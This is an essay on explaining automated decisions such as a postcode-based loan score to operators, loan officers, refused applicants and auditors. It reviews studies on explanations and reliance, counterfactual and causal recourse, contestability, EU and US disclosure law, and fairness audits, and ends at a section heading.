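Zednik's loan system expects a date of birth with the year first. A teller who puts the day first enters 12 October 1985 as 12101985 instead of 19851012, and a system that takes the first four digits as the year will treat the applicant as more than 800 years old. The form can catch this error by checking that the month is between 1 and 12, because anyone born since 1900 would appear to have been born in month 19 or 20. That check won't catch a teller who swaps only the month and the day, since 19851210 is also a real date.

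If an incorrect date gets through and the score looks strange, a feature attribution can point the teller to that field. The teller can then correct the date and resubmit the form to see whether the error caused the strange score. But the teller has to recognise that the score is strange, so the instructions should include a few sample applications with their usual scores.

Zednik warns that malicious operators could use detailed explanations, such as heatmaps, to design inputs that look normal but produce a very different output. A lender could limit this risk by showing tellers attributions only when they are tracing an error.

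### Noticing that conditions have changed

An input-output explanation is enough for all of this, but not for noticing that the system no longer suits the people it scores. When the employer in postcode A reopens, checking the form cannot reveal the change. A teller might hear several applicants say they are back at work, but would have no reason to report it without knowing that the score reflects defaults from the time of the closure.

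A system can also be less reliable for some people from the start. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a model that predicts deaths in hospital within 14 days, built from the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Its AUC was 0.86 for patients with circulatory diseases, 0.77 for those with tumours, and 0.75 for a group made up mainly of patients in palliative care. The person entering the data could not see this difference from a single prediction.

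Operators can often manage with a list of conditions in which to stop and ask someone, such as "a large local employer has opened or closed". The list is easy to follow, but it covers only the changes its author foresaw. Adding a sentence on why postcode A scores badly could help tellers recognise other changes. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for telling operators about a system's limits.

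Zednik's assignment therefore works for operators who only enter data and pass on results. If nobody else is watching for changed conditions, these operators also need part of the environmental explanation.

### Why executors might need to know what the score follows

An executor has to decide how far to rely on one output. Knowing that 0.794 means a high risk, as in Zednik's example, helps but isn't enough, because officers often have information the system lacks, such as that an applicant has just found a job.

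How much weight the officer should give the new job depends on why the score is high. If people in postcode A defaulted because they had lost their jobs, the new job removes most of the reason to refuse. If they defaulted because floods kept damaging their homes, it changes much less. An input-output explanation is the same in both cases, so the officer can't use it to decide how much the new job should count.

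If this is right, people who know only how a system turns inputs into outputs will probably often miss its mistakes, and catch more of them once they also know what the outputs track in the world.

### When people can see the whole formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) describes the best-known early test, a set of four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model, a simple formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom.

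In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups each had a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment, with its formula either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning each one's real price, and then estimated the prices of twelve more.

The last two apartments were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model priced both too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

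People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's outputs. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had an eight-feature formula hidden from them. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model, though those who saw a formula estimated the real price less accurately.

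On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying its prediction instead of overriding it.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, and got much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout.

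The formula is a complete input-output explanation, but it doesn't explain why more bathrooms go with higher prices. Presumably, apartments with more bathrooms usually had more bedrooms too. Someone who knew that could see why a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth another $350,000. None of the experiments tested whether telling people this would have helped.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

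*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

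The clinicians first judged two cases without AI. They then judged six with an AI model's scores for the three diseases, and the researchers randomly chose who would also see heatmaps. In three of the six cases, the model was biased. According to the trial's registration, as listed by Syfrah, a clinical trial website, there were three versions of the bias:

- high scores for pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over;
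- high scores for heart failure in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- high scores for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician saw only one of these versions, and the scores for the other two diseases were normal. A heatmap appeared whenever a score was above 50 out of 100.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table gives the changes from that baseline.

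| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. A hospital would therefore be unwise to rely on heatmaps as protection against a biased model, though the study doesn't prove that they are useless.

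The loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the researchers had expected people to notice the problem, because the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlighted bones. The researchers had trained the model in that example to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia model.

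### What newer studies add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. People given AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people given predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). A gain of 0.09 means that the average person given explanations does better than about 54% of people given only predictions. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over predictions alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

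It made no significant difference whether the explanation was a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples. This isn't evidence against Zednik's view, because feature attributions and counterfactuals are both input-output explanations. Similar examples come closer to an environmental explanation if they include what happened to the people in them.

In medical imaging, an explanation's effect may depend on its type. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked explanations based on examples or medical concepts to improvements in both opinions and decisions. The review calls this evidence "methodologically fragile",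 so it is a reason to test such explanations rather than assume they work.

A small average gain can also hide an increase in agreement with wrong outputs. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy didn't change meaningfully. *Proto-Caps* reports that explanations improved six radiologists' lung nodule diagnoses when the model was right and tended to make them worse when it was wrong.

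The most useful clue about what executors lack comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 74 studies. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, which is a harder test than Haag's. When participants got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the right answer after each case, it did better by 0.3, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

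Learning the right answers shows people how well a system's outputs match the world, which is part of what an environmental explanation provides. But only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that learned the answers, and none randomly assigned who did, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Learning some right answers may also not be enough to catch mistakes on unusual cases. In the practice round of the apartment experiments, participants learned the real prices of ten ordinary apartments, but many still missed the mistakes on unusual ones.

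### Wrong kind, unreadable or unchecked?

People may miss a wrong output because the explanation leaves out what they need, because they can't understand the explanation, or because they don't use it to check the output. Each problem needs a different remedy, but most experiments can't show which problem occurred.

The apartment experiments come closest. People who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model's outputs well, so poor understanding probably didn't cause their mistakes. People who saw the eight-feature formula predicted the outputs worst of all, so poor understanding may have contributed to theirs. The note about unusual apartments helped, which suggests that people had failed to check the layout. But the note also told them that few apartments are like this one, so it may have helped by supplying missing information as well as by drawing attention to the layout.

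The clinician study can't separate the three. To use the heatmap of the bones, a clinician had to realise that bone density reflects age, and then suspect that the model gave every old patient a high score. A sentence in plain words would have told them this directly, but no group received one. Some clinicians may also have ignored the heatmaps. The registered outcomes were the accuracy of diagnoses and treatment choices, which can't show where the reasoning failed.

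Other studies suggest that all three problems occur:

- **Unreadable:** In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several heart-care professionals could not at first make sense of the labels and units on a chart of Shapley values. A brief explanation was enough to solve this.
- **Unchecked:** de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) found that giving people only part of an explanation encouraged critical thinking and made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions.
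- **Wrong kind:** In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not the logic by which the system classified the cancer.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. Since "causal" has at least three senses, the result supports Zednik only if the experimenters meant the environmental one.

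A direct test could repeat the clinician study with a third group that reads "this model gives high pneumonia scores to all patients over 80, whether or not they have pneumonia". The researchers would also ask all participants what the explanation meant and record whether they looked at it. For now, the claim that executors need environmental explanations is well argued but has little direct evidence.

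### Writing an explanation for an executor

An explanation for the loan officer could read: "About 70 of every 100 past borrowers from postcode A failed to repay. Most of them had lost their jobs when the main employer closed, but that employer has since reopened. The score is not based on this applicant's job or income. Check both before you refuse."

This gives the officer a reason to look for particular facts and makes clear that the score doesn't include them. A chart of feature attributions would add nothing here. It might help with a system that has many inputs, but the heart-care professionals wanted normal ranges next to the values so they could judge whether a value was unusual.

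The writer also has to decide when the officer sees the score. Asking for the officer's own judgement first seems worthwhile. It probably helped in the third apartment experiment, and *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites other evidence that it reduces overreliance. It takes extra time, so a lender might reserve it for unusual applications or large loans. A note that flags unusual cases takes less time.

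Mansi and colleagues advise creators to state what they expect people to do with each piece of information, and then to test whether people do it. Here, the creators expect officers to check the applicant's job. If officers read the explanation and refuse the applicant without checking, the explanation has failed, even if they say it is clear.

### Measuring whether it works

Trust and satisfaction are poor measures of success. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose loan officers decide 100 old cases with known outcomes, and the score points to the right decision in 80 of them.

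| | Follow the score when it is right | Follow the score when it is wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 74 |
| With explanation | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 |

With the explanation, the officers made six more right decisions, but only because they agreed with the score more often and it is usually right. Their agreement rose by 10 percentage points whether the score was right or wrong, so they became no better at telling right scores from wrong ones. If the score were right in just 40 of 100 cases, the same change would reduce the number of right decisions from 62 to 60. In general, if agreement rises by d on right and wrong scores alike, and the score is right in a share p of cases, accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1).

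*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures appropriate reliance by counting people as right when they follow correct advice or override incorrect advice. Explanations raised this measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on agreement did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, so there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish the two. A report on any explanation should therefore give separate rates for following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice.

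An officer who agrees with a score may have reached the same view independently. To measure how far the score changed someone's mind, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

An officer who first puts the risk at 30%, sees a score of 70% and settles on 60% has a weight of advice of 30/40, or 0.75. The measure can't be calculated if the first estimate equals the score, and a high value is good only when the score is right.

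To isolate the effect of the explanation, the lender can record the officer's decision before showing the score, after showing the score, and again after showing the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this kind of staged design and recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors. Testing officers later without the system is also worthwhile. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, found that wrong explanations attached to correct advice left participants with flawed ways of doing the task themselves.

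These tests need many cases in which the score is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 50% to 40%, a lender needs nearly 400 decisions on wrong scores with the explanation and as many without it. It needs more decisions if the same few officers make them all. A pilot with 20 wrong scores can show that officers misread an explanation, but it is too small to show that the explanation is safe.

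## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why, get a loan next time, or have the refusal overturned. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes much the same three aims for explanations of automated decisions. Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time. Contestability means having good enough information to demand that the lender revoke a past decision.

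Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that people who seek recourse and people who contest a decision start from opposite assumptions. Those seeking recourse accept the decision and trust the lender's advice, while those contesting it suspect an error, which the lender may prefer that nobody finds.

According to Zednik, people affected by a decision ask a why-question, which calls for facts about the world. But machine-learning research now standardly offers them counterfactual explanations, which answer a what-question.

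### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough.

Many changes could turn a refusal into an approval, so the usual method searches for the smallest. If x is the real application and y′ is the score the applicant needs, the search looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

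λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the altered application's score is from the target, and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The search raises the weight λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Starting the search from several random points can produce different counterfactuals, which may be more useful to the applicant than one.

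The result depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much input k typically varies between people. If it is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for savings, then £8,000 more income counts as the same size of change as £2,000 more savings. This distance also tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to read.

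They tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For each of five students, they searched for a change that would have given an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, in one case to −1.6. With the distance described above, it left grade averages alone and changed the exam scores. It also changed the race of both Black students to white but did not change any white student's race, so the network was evidently predicting lower grades for the Black students because of their race.

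The method requires no knowledge of the world. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual explanation to a statement about what someone believes, which can be true even if the belief is false. If someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, it is true that they would not have trusted a Leo, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

For the applicant from postcode A, the counterfactual explanation is that any other postcode would have lowered the score to 0.2. That is accurate advice for getting a lower score, but moving house doesn't make anyone more able to repay. If the rent is higher at the new address, the applicant will get the better score despite being less able to repay.

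### Advice that takes cause and effect into account

A counterfactual explanation describes a different application that would have succeeded, but doesn't explain how the applicant could get there. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that it can be poor advice, because changing one thing in real life often changes others.

In their main example, a lender approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. A search that treats the two inputs as independent finds two ways to make up the missing $25,000: raise the balance by $5,000 or raise the salary by $25,000.

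Now suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. Working out the effect of a raise takes three steps:

1. **Find the personal amount.** 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, so this applicant has $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. **Change the salary.** Set it to $85,000.
3. **Recalculate everything that depends on it.** The balance becomes 30% of $85,000, plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000.

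| | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Raise only the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise only the salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the salary and let savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The raise recommended under the causal model is therefore $10,000, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual. The comparison with the other counterfactual is less clear, because $5,000 more in the bank is the smaller change in dollars. Karimi and colleagues conclude that the raise takes about half as much effort, but only because they divide each change by the range of that input, and salaries in their simulated population vary much more than balances. A real applicant might find it easier to borrow $5,000 from a relative than to find a job that pays 13% more. The equation also leaves out the time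 the extra savings would take to build up.

Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers who learn that a higher field would have had a better predicted yield. If the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving uphill changes both the altitude and the temperature the model uses, and the predicted yield may not improve.

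They also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. The causal method recommended waiting a year and applying for $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, following the older methods' advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice for one type of model and 65% more for another.

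These savings are real only if the causal model is right. The researchers fitted straight lines to the data and treated them as the true relations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that learning such a model from data means assuming there are no hidden common causes, which can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues think it would be extremely hard for companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to lay people.

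A lender without a causal model can still use Karimi and colleagues' distinction between three kinds of input. Some, such as race, can't change. Others, such as a credit score, can change only through something else. A person can act directly on the rest, such as a bank balance. Advice should name only this last kind, which rules out "improve your credit score".

Causal recourse still counts moving house as valid recourse, because moving changes the postcode and the score. The causal model describes only how the inputs affect each other, as salary affects savings. The environmental relation f′ connects the inputs to repayment, so only evidence about f′ can show whether a recommended change would also make the applicant more likely to repay. Paying off a debt probably would. If the lender knows that a change affects only the score, it should say so in the advice.

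### Why a counterfactual often misses the error

Wachter and colleagues also expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote are much more doubtful. They set a fairly low standard, under which the information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They also limit the discussion to fully automated decisions. Even so, counterfactuals often fall short in the three kinds of case Huang and Grote examine.

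Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs and was turned down. A lawsuit alleged that the employers' algorithm used personality tests that were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. It would have helped Behm to know that with a better test result, he would have got an interview. To prove discrimination, he would still have had to go beyond this counterfactual and show that his condition caused the result and didn't affect his work.

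It might be equally true that he would have got an interview with more work experience. An employer who gives only that explanation is accurate but reveals nothing worth contesting. Huang and Grote call this selective choice "explanation hacking", a term from earlier work. A well-meaning employer might make the same choice, because good recourse advice names things people can change, while evidence of discrimination usually involves things they can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual will therefore rarely both give useful advice and reveal discrimination.

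Checking each protected characteristic separately isn't enough either. A system might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations to check, five give 31, and ten give 1,023.

A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model may well be right about most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual doesn't mention iron, so it helps him only if he already knows why a vegan diet matters.

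This case supports Zednik's view better than anything in his own paper. If the hospital had added "because vegans often get too little iron", Yaojun could have objected straight away. That clause is an environmental explanation, and it gives him the medical knowledge that Huang and Grote assume he must already have.

A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation that gives the highest acceptable ratio would reveal the mistake, since she could calculate that hers is already lower. One about her savings would not, and the bank cannot know which she needs. Huang and Grote propose showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

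The second lender is a harder case than any of these. The error is in the branch's records of late payments, while the applicant's postcode is correct, the system applies its table properly, and no counterfactual is misleading. Huang and Grote mostly set aside such errors by assuming that somebody has tested the model and found it accurate overall. They treat a whole model's reliability as a matter of "justification", which experts should establish and the public is entitled to hear about.

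That division of labour is sensible, because an applicant can't audit a loan book. But the applicant at the second lender needs this information to contest their refusal. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability allows for this, since it covers any useful information, not just explanations of the model. The lender would have to give the applicant the same facts about its records that a loan officer needs.

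### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own what-if questions. Behm could have asked what would have happened if his test result had been better, and then if his race had been different. The employer would no longer choose which counterfactuals he saw.

The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People then have to choose which to ask. They could start with the most likely error, or spread their questions across different kinds of input, such as personal characteristics and finances. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a model card, a short document about how a model performs and how its developers designed it, along with a list of the inputs that matter most on average.

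Many people would still not know what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to the personality test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. They recommend case workers who would know the law, the field and the model, and could ask the right questions, as a good doctor does.

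This would cost money and could conflict with trade secrets. It could also help people game the system, which well-off people are usually best placed to do. Huang and Grote accept these drawbacks but do not say when they would become too great.

They also argue for the proposal without testing it. A trial could give volunteers refusals that contain a planted error, let some ask five questions, give others both the five questions and a case worker, and count how many in each group find the error. For the postcode system, two questions reveal everything the applicant could learn from the model, but neither would reveal the second lender's bookkeeping.

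### What lay people learn from "if" and "because"

Psychologists have compared counterfactual explanations with what they call causal ones. Both kinds are about inputs, so these experiments don't test Zednik's distinction. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used an imaginary app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The matching causal explanation was that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. An environmental explanation would have covered how alcohol builds up in the blood.

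The 127 participants judged 40 cases, and after each one they learned the app's answer, with a counterfactual explanation, a causal explanation or neither. They then judged 40 new cases without help. Over both rounds, they agreed with the app 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and neither was statistically significant. People were noticeably more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations than with the causal ones, and trusted the app more, although they learned about the same amount from both.

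People also found it easier to learn about inputs with two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, than about quantities such as body weight. Warren and colleagues suggest that "change your credit score from bad to good" may be easier to understand than "raise it from 3.4 to 4.6".

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four more experiments. In each, some participants used the drinking app and others used an app about unfamiliar chemicals. When 177 people predicted the app's answers, the two kinds of explanation again worked equally well. When another 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions overall. But for bad outcomes, such as being over the limit, causal explanations worked better. Celar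 and Byrne think this may be because a causal explanation of a bad outcome states that outcome directly, while a counterfactual describes how things could have gone well.

A loan refusal is a bad outcome, so this is a reason to include both a causal and a counterfactual explanation in the letter: "We refused because your postcode is A. With any other postcode, we would have approved." The evidence is thin, since it comes from people deciding whether to drive, which is quite unlike reading a refusal.

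In the last two experiments, the app's answers and explanations were always wrong. People rated the explanations about drinking as less helpful than those about chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice that something was wrong. Most applicants know little about credit scoring, so they may not notice a bad explanation of a refusal.

### When an explanation makes people give up

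An explanation can also make people less inclined to contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on seven-point scales. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

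This is good for the courts only when the ruling is right, although the researchers present it as good news. If an explanation discourages people with a strong case as much as people with a hopeless one, more wrong rulings will stand. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can make people feel respected without helping them find a mistake. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of being able to contest a ruling, correcting errors and respecting the person's dignity.

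The participants also had nothing at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it.

### What the law requires

The main European rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Zednik expected "the logic involved" to mean the relations in the world that the system's behaviour follows. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

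On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's highest court ruled on what explanation people are owed when an automated credit assessment affects them. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must enable the customer to understand which of their personal data were used, and how. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

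The Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, or very close to one, so it is an input-output explanation. Both lenders could follow it by giving the same sentence about postcodes. However, the Court also holds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision. An applicant could argue that a sentence doesn't enable a challenge if it is identical for sound and unsound records, though nothing in the press release suggests that the Court had this in mind.

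datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site, adds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step satisfies the judgment. A mechanistic explanation is therefore not what the customer should get. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

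Some observers think the right is worth little in practice. The blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes several 2026 papers that support this view. One, by three researchers in Germany, shows that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, so it also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision using a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The "main elements" of a refusal would include the postcode and the limit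 of 0.5, which is again an input-output explanation. The system's role in the procedure, such as whether the officer could have overruled the score, is a separate matter that none of Zednik's questions quite covers.

This right, set out in Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, a regulation that came into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are separate from the individual's right in Article 86, so a lender would need to check the amended text to see whether the right was postponed too.

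From 20 November 2026, lenders in the EU must also follow national laws that implement the new Consumer Credit Directive. If a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated processing, Article 18 lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks involved, and for a human review. The GDPR also uses the word "logic", so national courts may well read it the same way here. Article 18 also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A system that uses only a postcode would probably break this rule however well the lender explained it. Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a good environmental explanation, but the rule applies to the assessment, and the lender doesn't have to put the evidence in the letter.

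US law requires less explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells them they can ask for the reasons. Under the official commentary on the regulation behind these notices, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the time was too short. This is an input-output explanation that omits even the direction of the factor's effect, so it may not be enough for recourse. The duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, so it doesn't depend on the regulator's current guidance about algorithms.

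### Writing the refusal letter

None of these laws prevents a lender from giving more than the minimum. The first lender could write:

"We refused your application because our system gave it a risk score of 0.7, and we refuse loans at 0.5 or above. The system uses only your postcode, which we have recorded as A. With any other postcode, your score would have been 0.2 and we would have approved the loan. Moving would change your score, but would not in itself make you more able to repay."

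"Postcode A scores badly because about 70 of every 100 past borrowers there failed to repay, compared with 20 elsewhere. These figures cover 2019 to 2023. We count a loan as unpaid after three missed payments in a row. If your postcode is wrong, or if these figures don't fit your situation, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision."

Stating the recorded postcode lets an applicant in Aisha's position find a mistake in the data. The repayment figures give someone with a steady income a reason to object, as the clause about iron would have done for Yaojun. The sentence about missed payments would be awkward for the second lender. It would first have to find out how each branch records a default, and might then discover its own error.

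To test the letter, the lender can send volunteers versions with planted errors, such as a wrong postcode or an odd definition of default, and see who notices. A fall in requests for review doesn't show that the letter works. Suppose 20 of every 100 refusals are mistaken, and a new letter cuts the number of applicants who ask for a review from 50 to 30. If all 20 people with mistaken refusals are still among the 30, the letter has saved everyone time. If only 8 are, the letter has led 12 people to accept a decision they could have overturned.

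## Explaining a system to auditors and regulators

An examiner has to judge a lender's system for everyone it scores, whereas a refused applicant can dispute only one decision. The examiner must establish whether the system does what the lender claims, whether it refuses people on lawful grounds, and whether it will keep doing both.

Input-output tests can settle some of this. If the lender claims that the score ignores birthplace, an examiner can submit the same application with several birthplaces and see whether the score changes. The examiner can also rerun last year's applications to find out whether the lender has altered the system since.

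Both lenders would claim that 70 of every 100 borrowers in postcode A failed to repay, but only one would be right, so the claim needs other evidence. An examiner needs the dates on which individual payments arrived, because the branch's own list of defaults would repeat the branch's mistake. Whether the system will keep working also depends on conditions outside it, since the employer could reopen without any change in the system's outputs.

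### Birthplace has no weight, but refusals differ

Of the 100 applicants in the earlier example, 50 were born abroad, and 40 of those live in postcode A. Of the 50 born in the country, only 10 do. The average scores are therefore:

- foreign-born: (40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.6
- born in the country: (10 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.3

The lender refuses everyone from postcode A, which means 80% of foreign-born applicants and 20% of the others, so foreign-born applicants get loans at a quarter of the rate of everyone else. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in the United States, any ratio below 80% is a warning sign.

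An examiner who looked only at birthplace's feature attribution could miss this, since its interventional Shapley value is 0 for every applicant. The conditional version would detect it here, but not always. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that works like this. Half of the first group score 1 point above average and half score 1 point below, while half of the second group score 2 points above and half score 2 points below. Both versions give group membership a value of 0, because the system doesn't use it and knowing it doesn't change the expected score. But a lender that refused anyone more than 1.5 points above average would refuse half of the second group and nobody in the first. Examiners should therefore compare refusals between groups directly.

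Mougan and colleagues propose training a second model to predict each person's group from their feature attributions. If it predicts better than chance, the system treats the groups differently, even if the differences cancel out in the final scores. For the loan system, the postcode's attribution is +0.25 in postcode A and −0.25 elsewhere, so the second model could predict birthplace correctly 80% of the time. The result would be the same at both lenders, because the method doesn't use repayment records.

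### Is the postcode standing in for birthplace?

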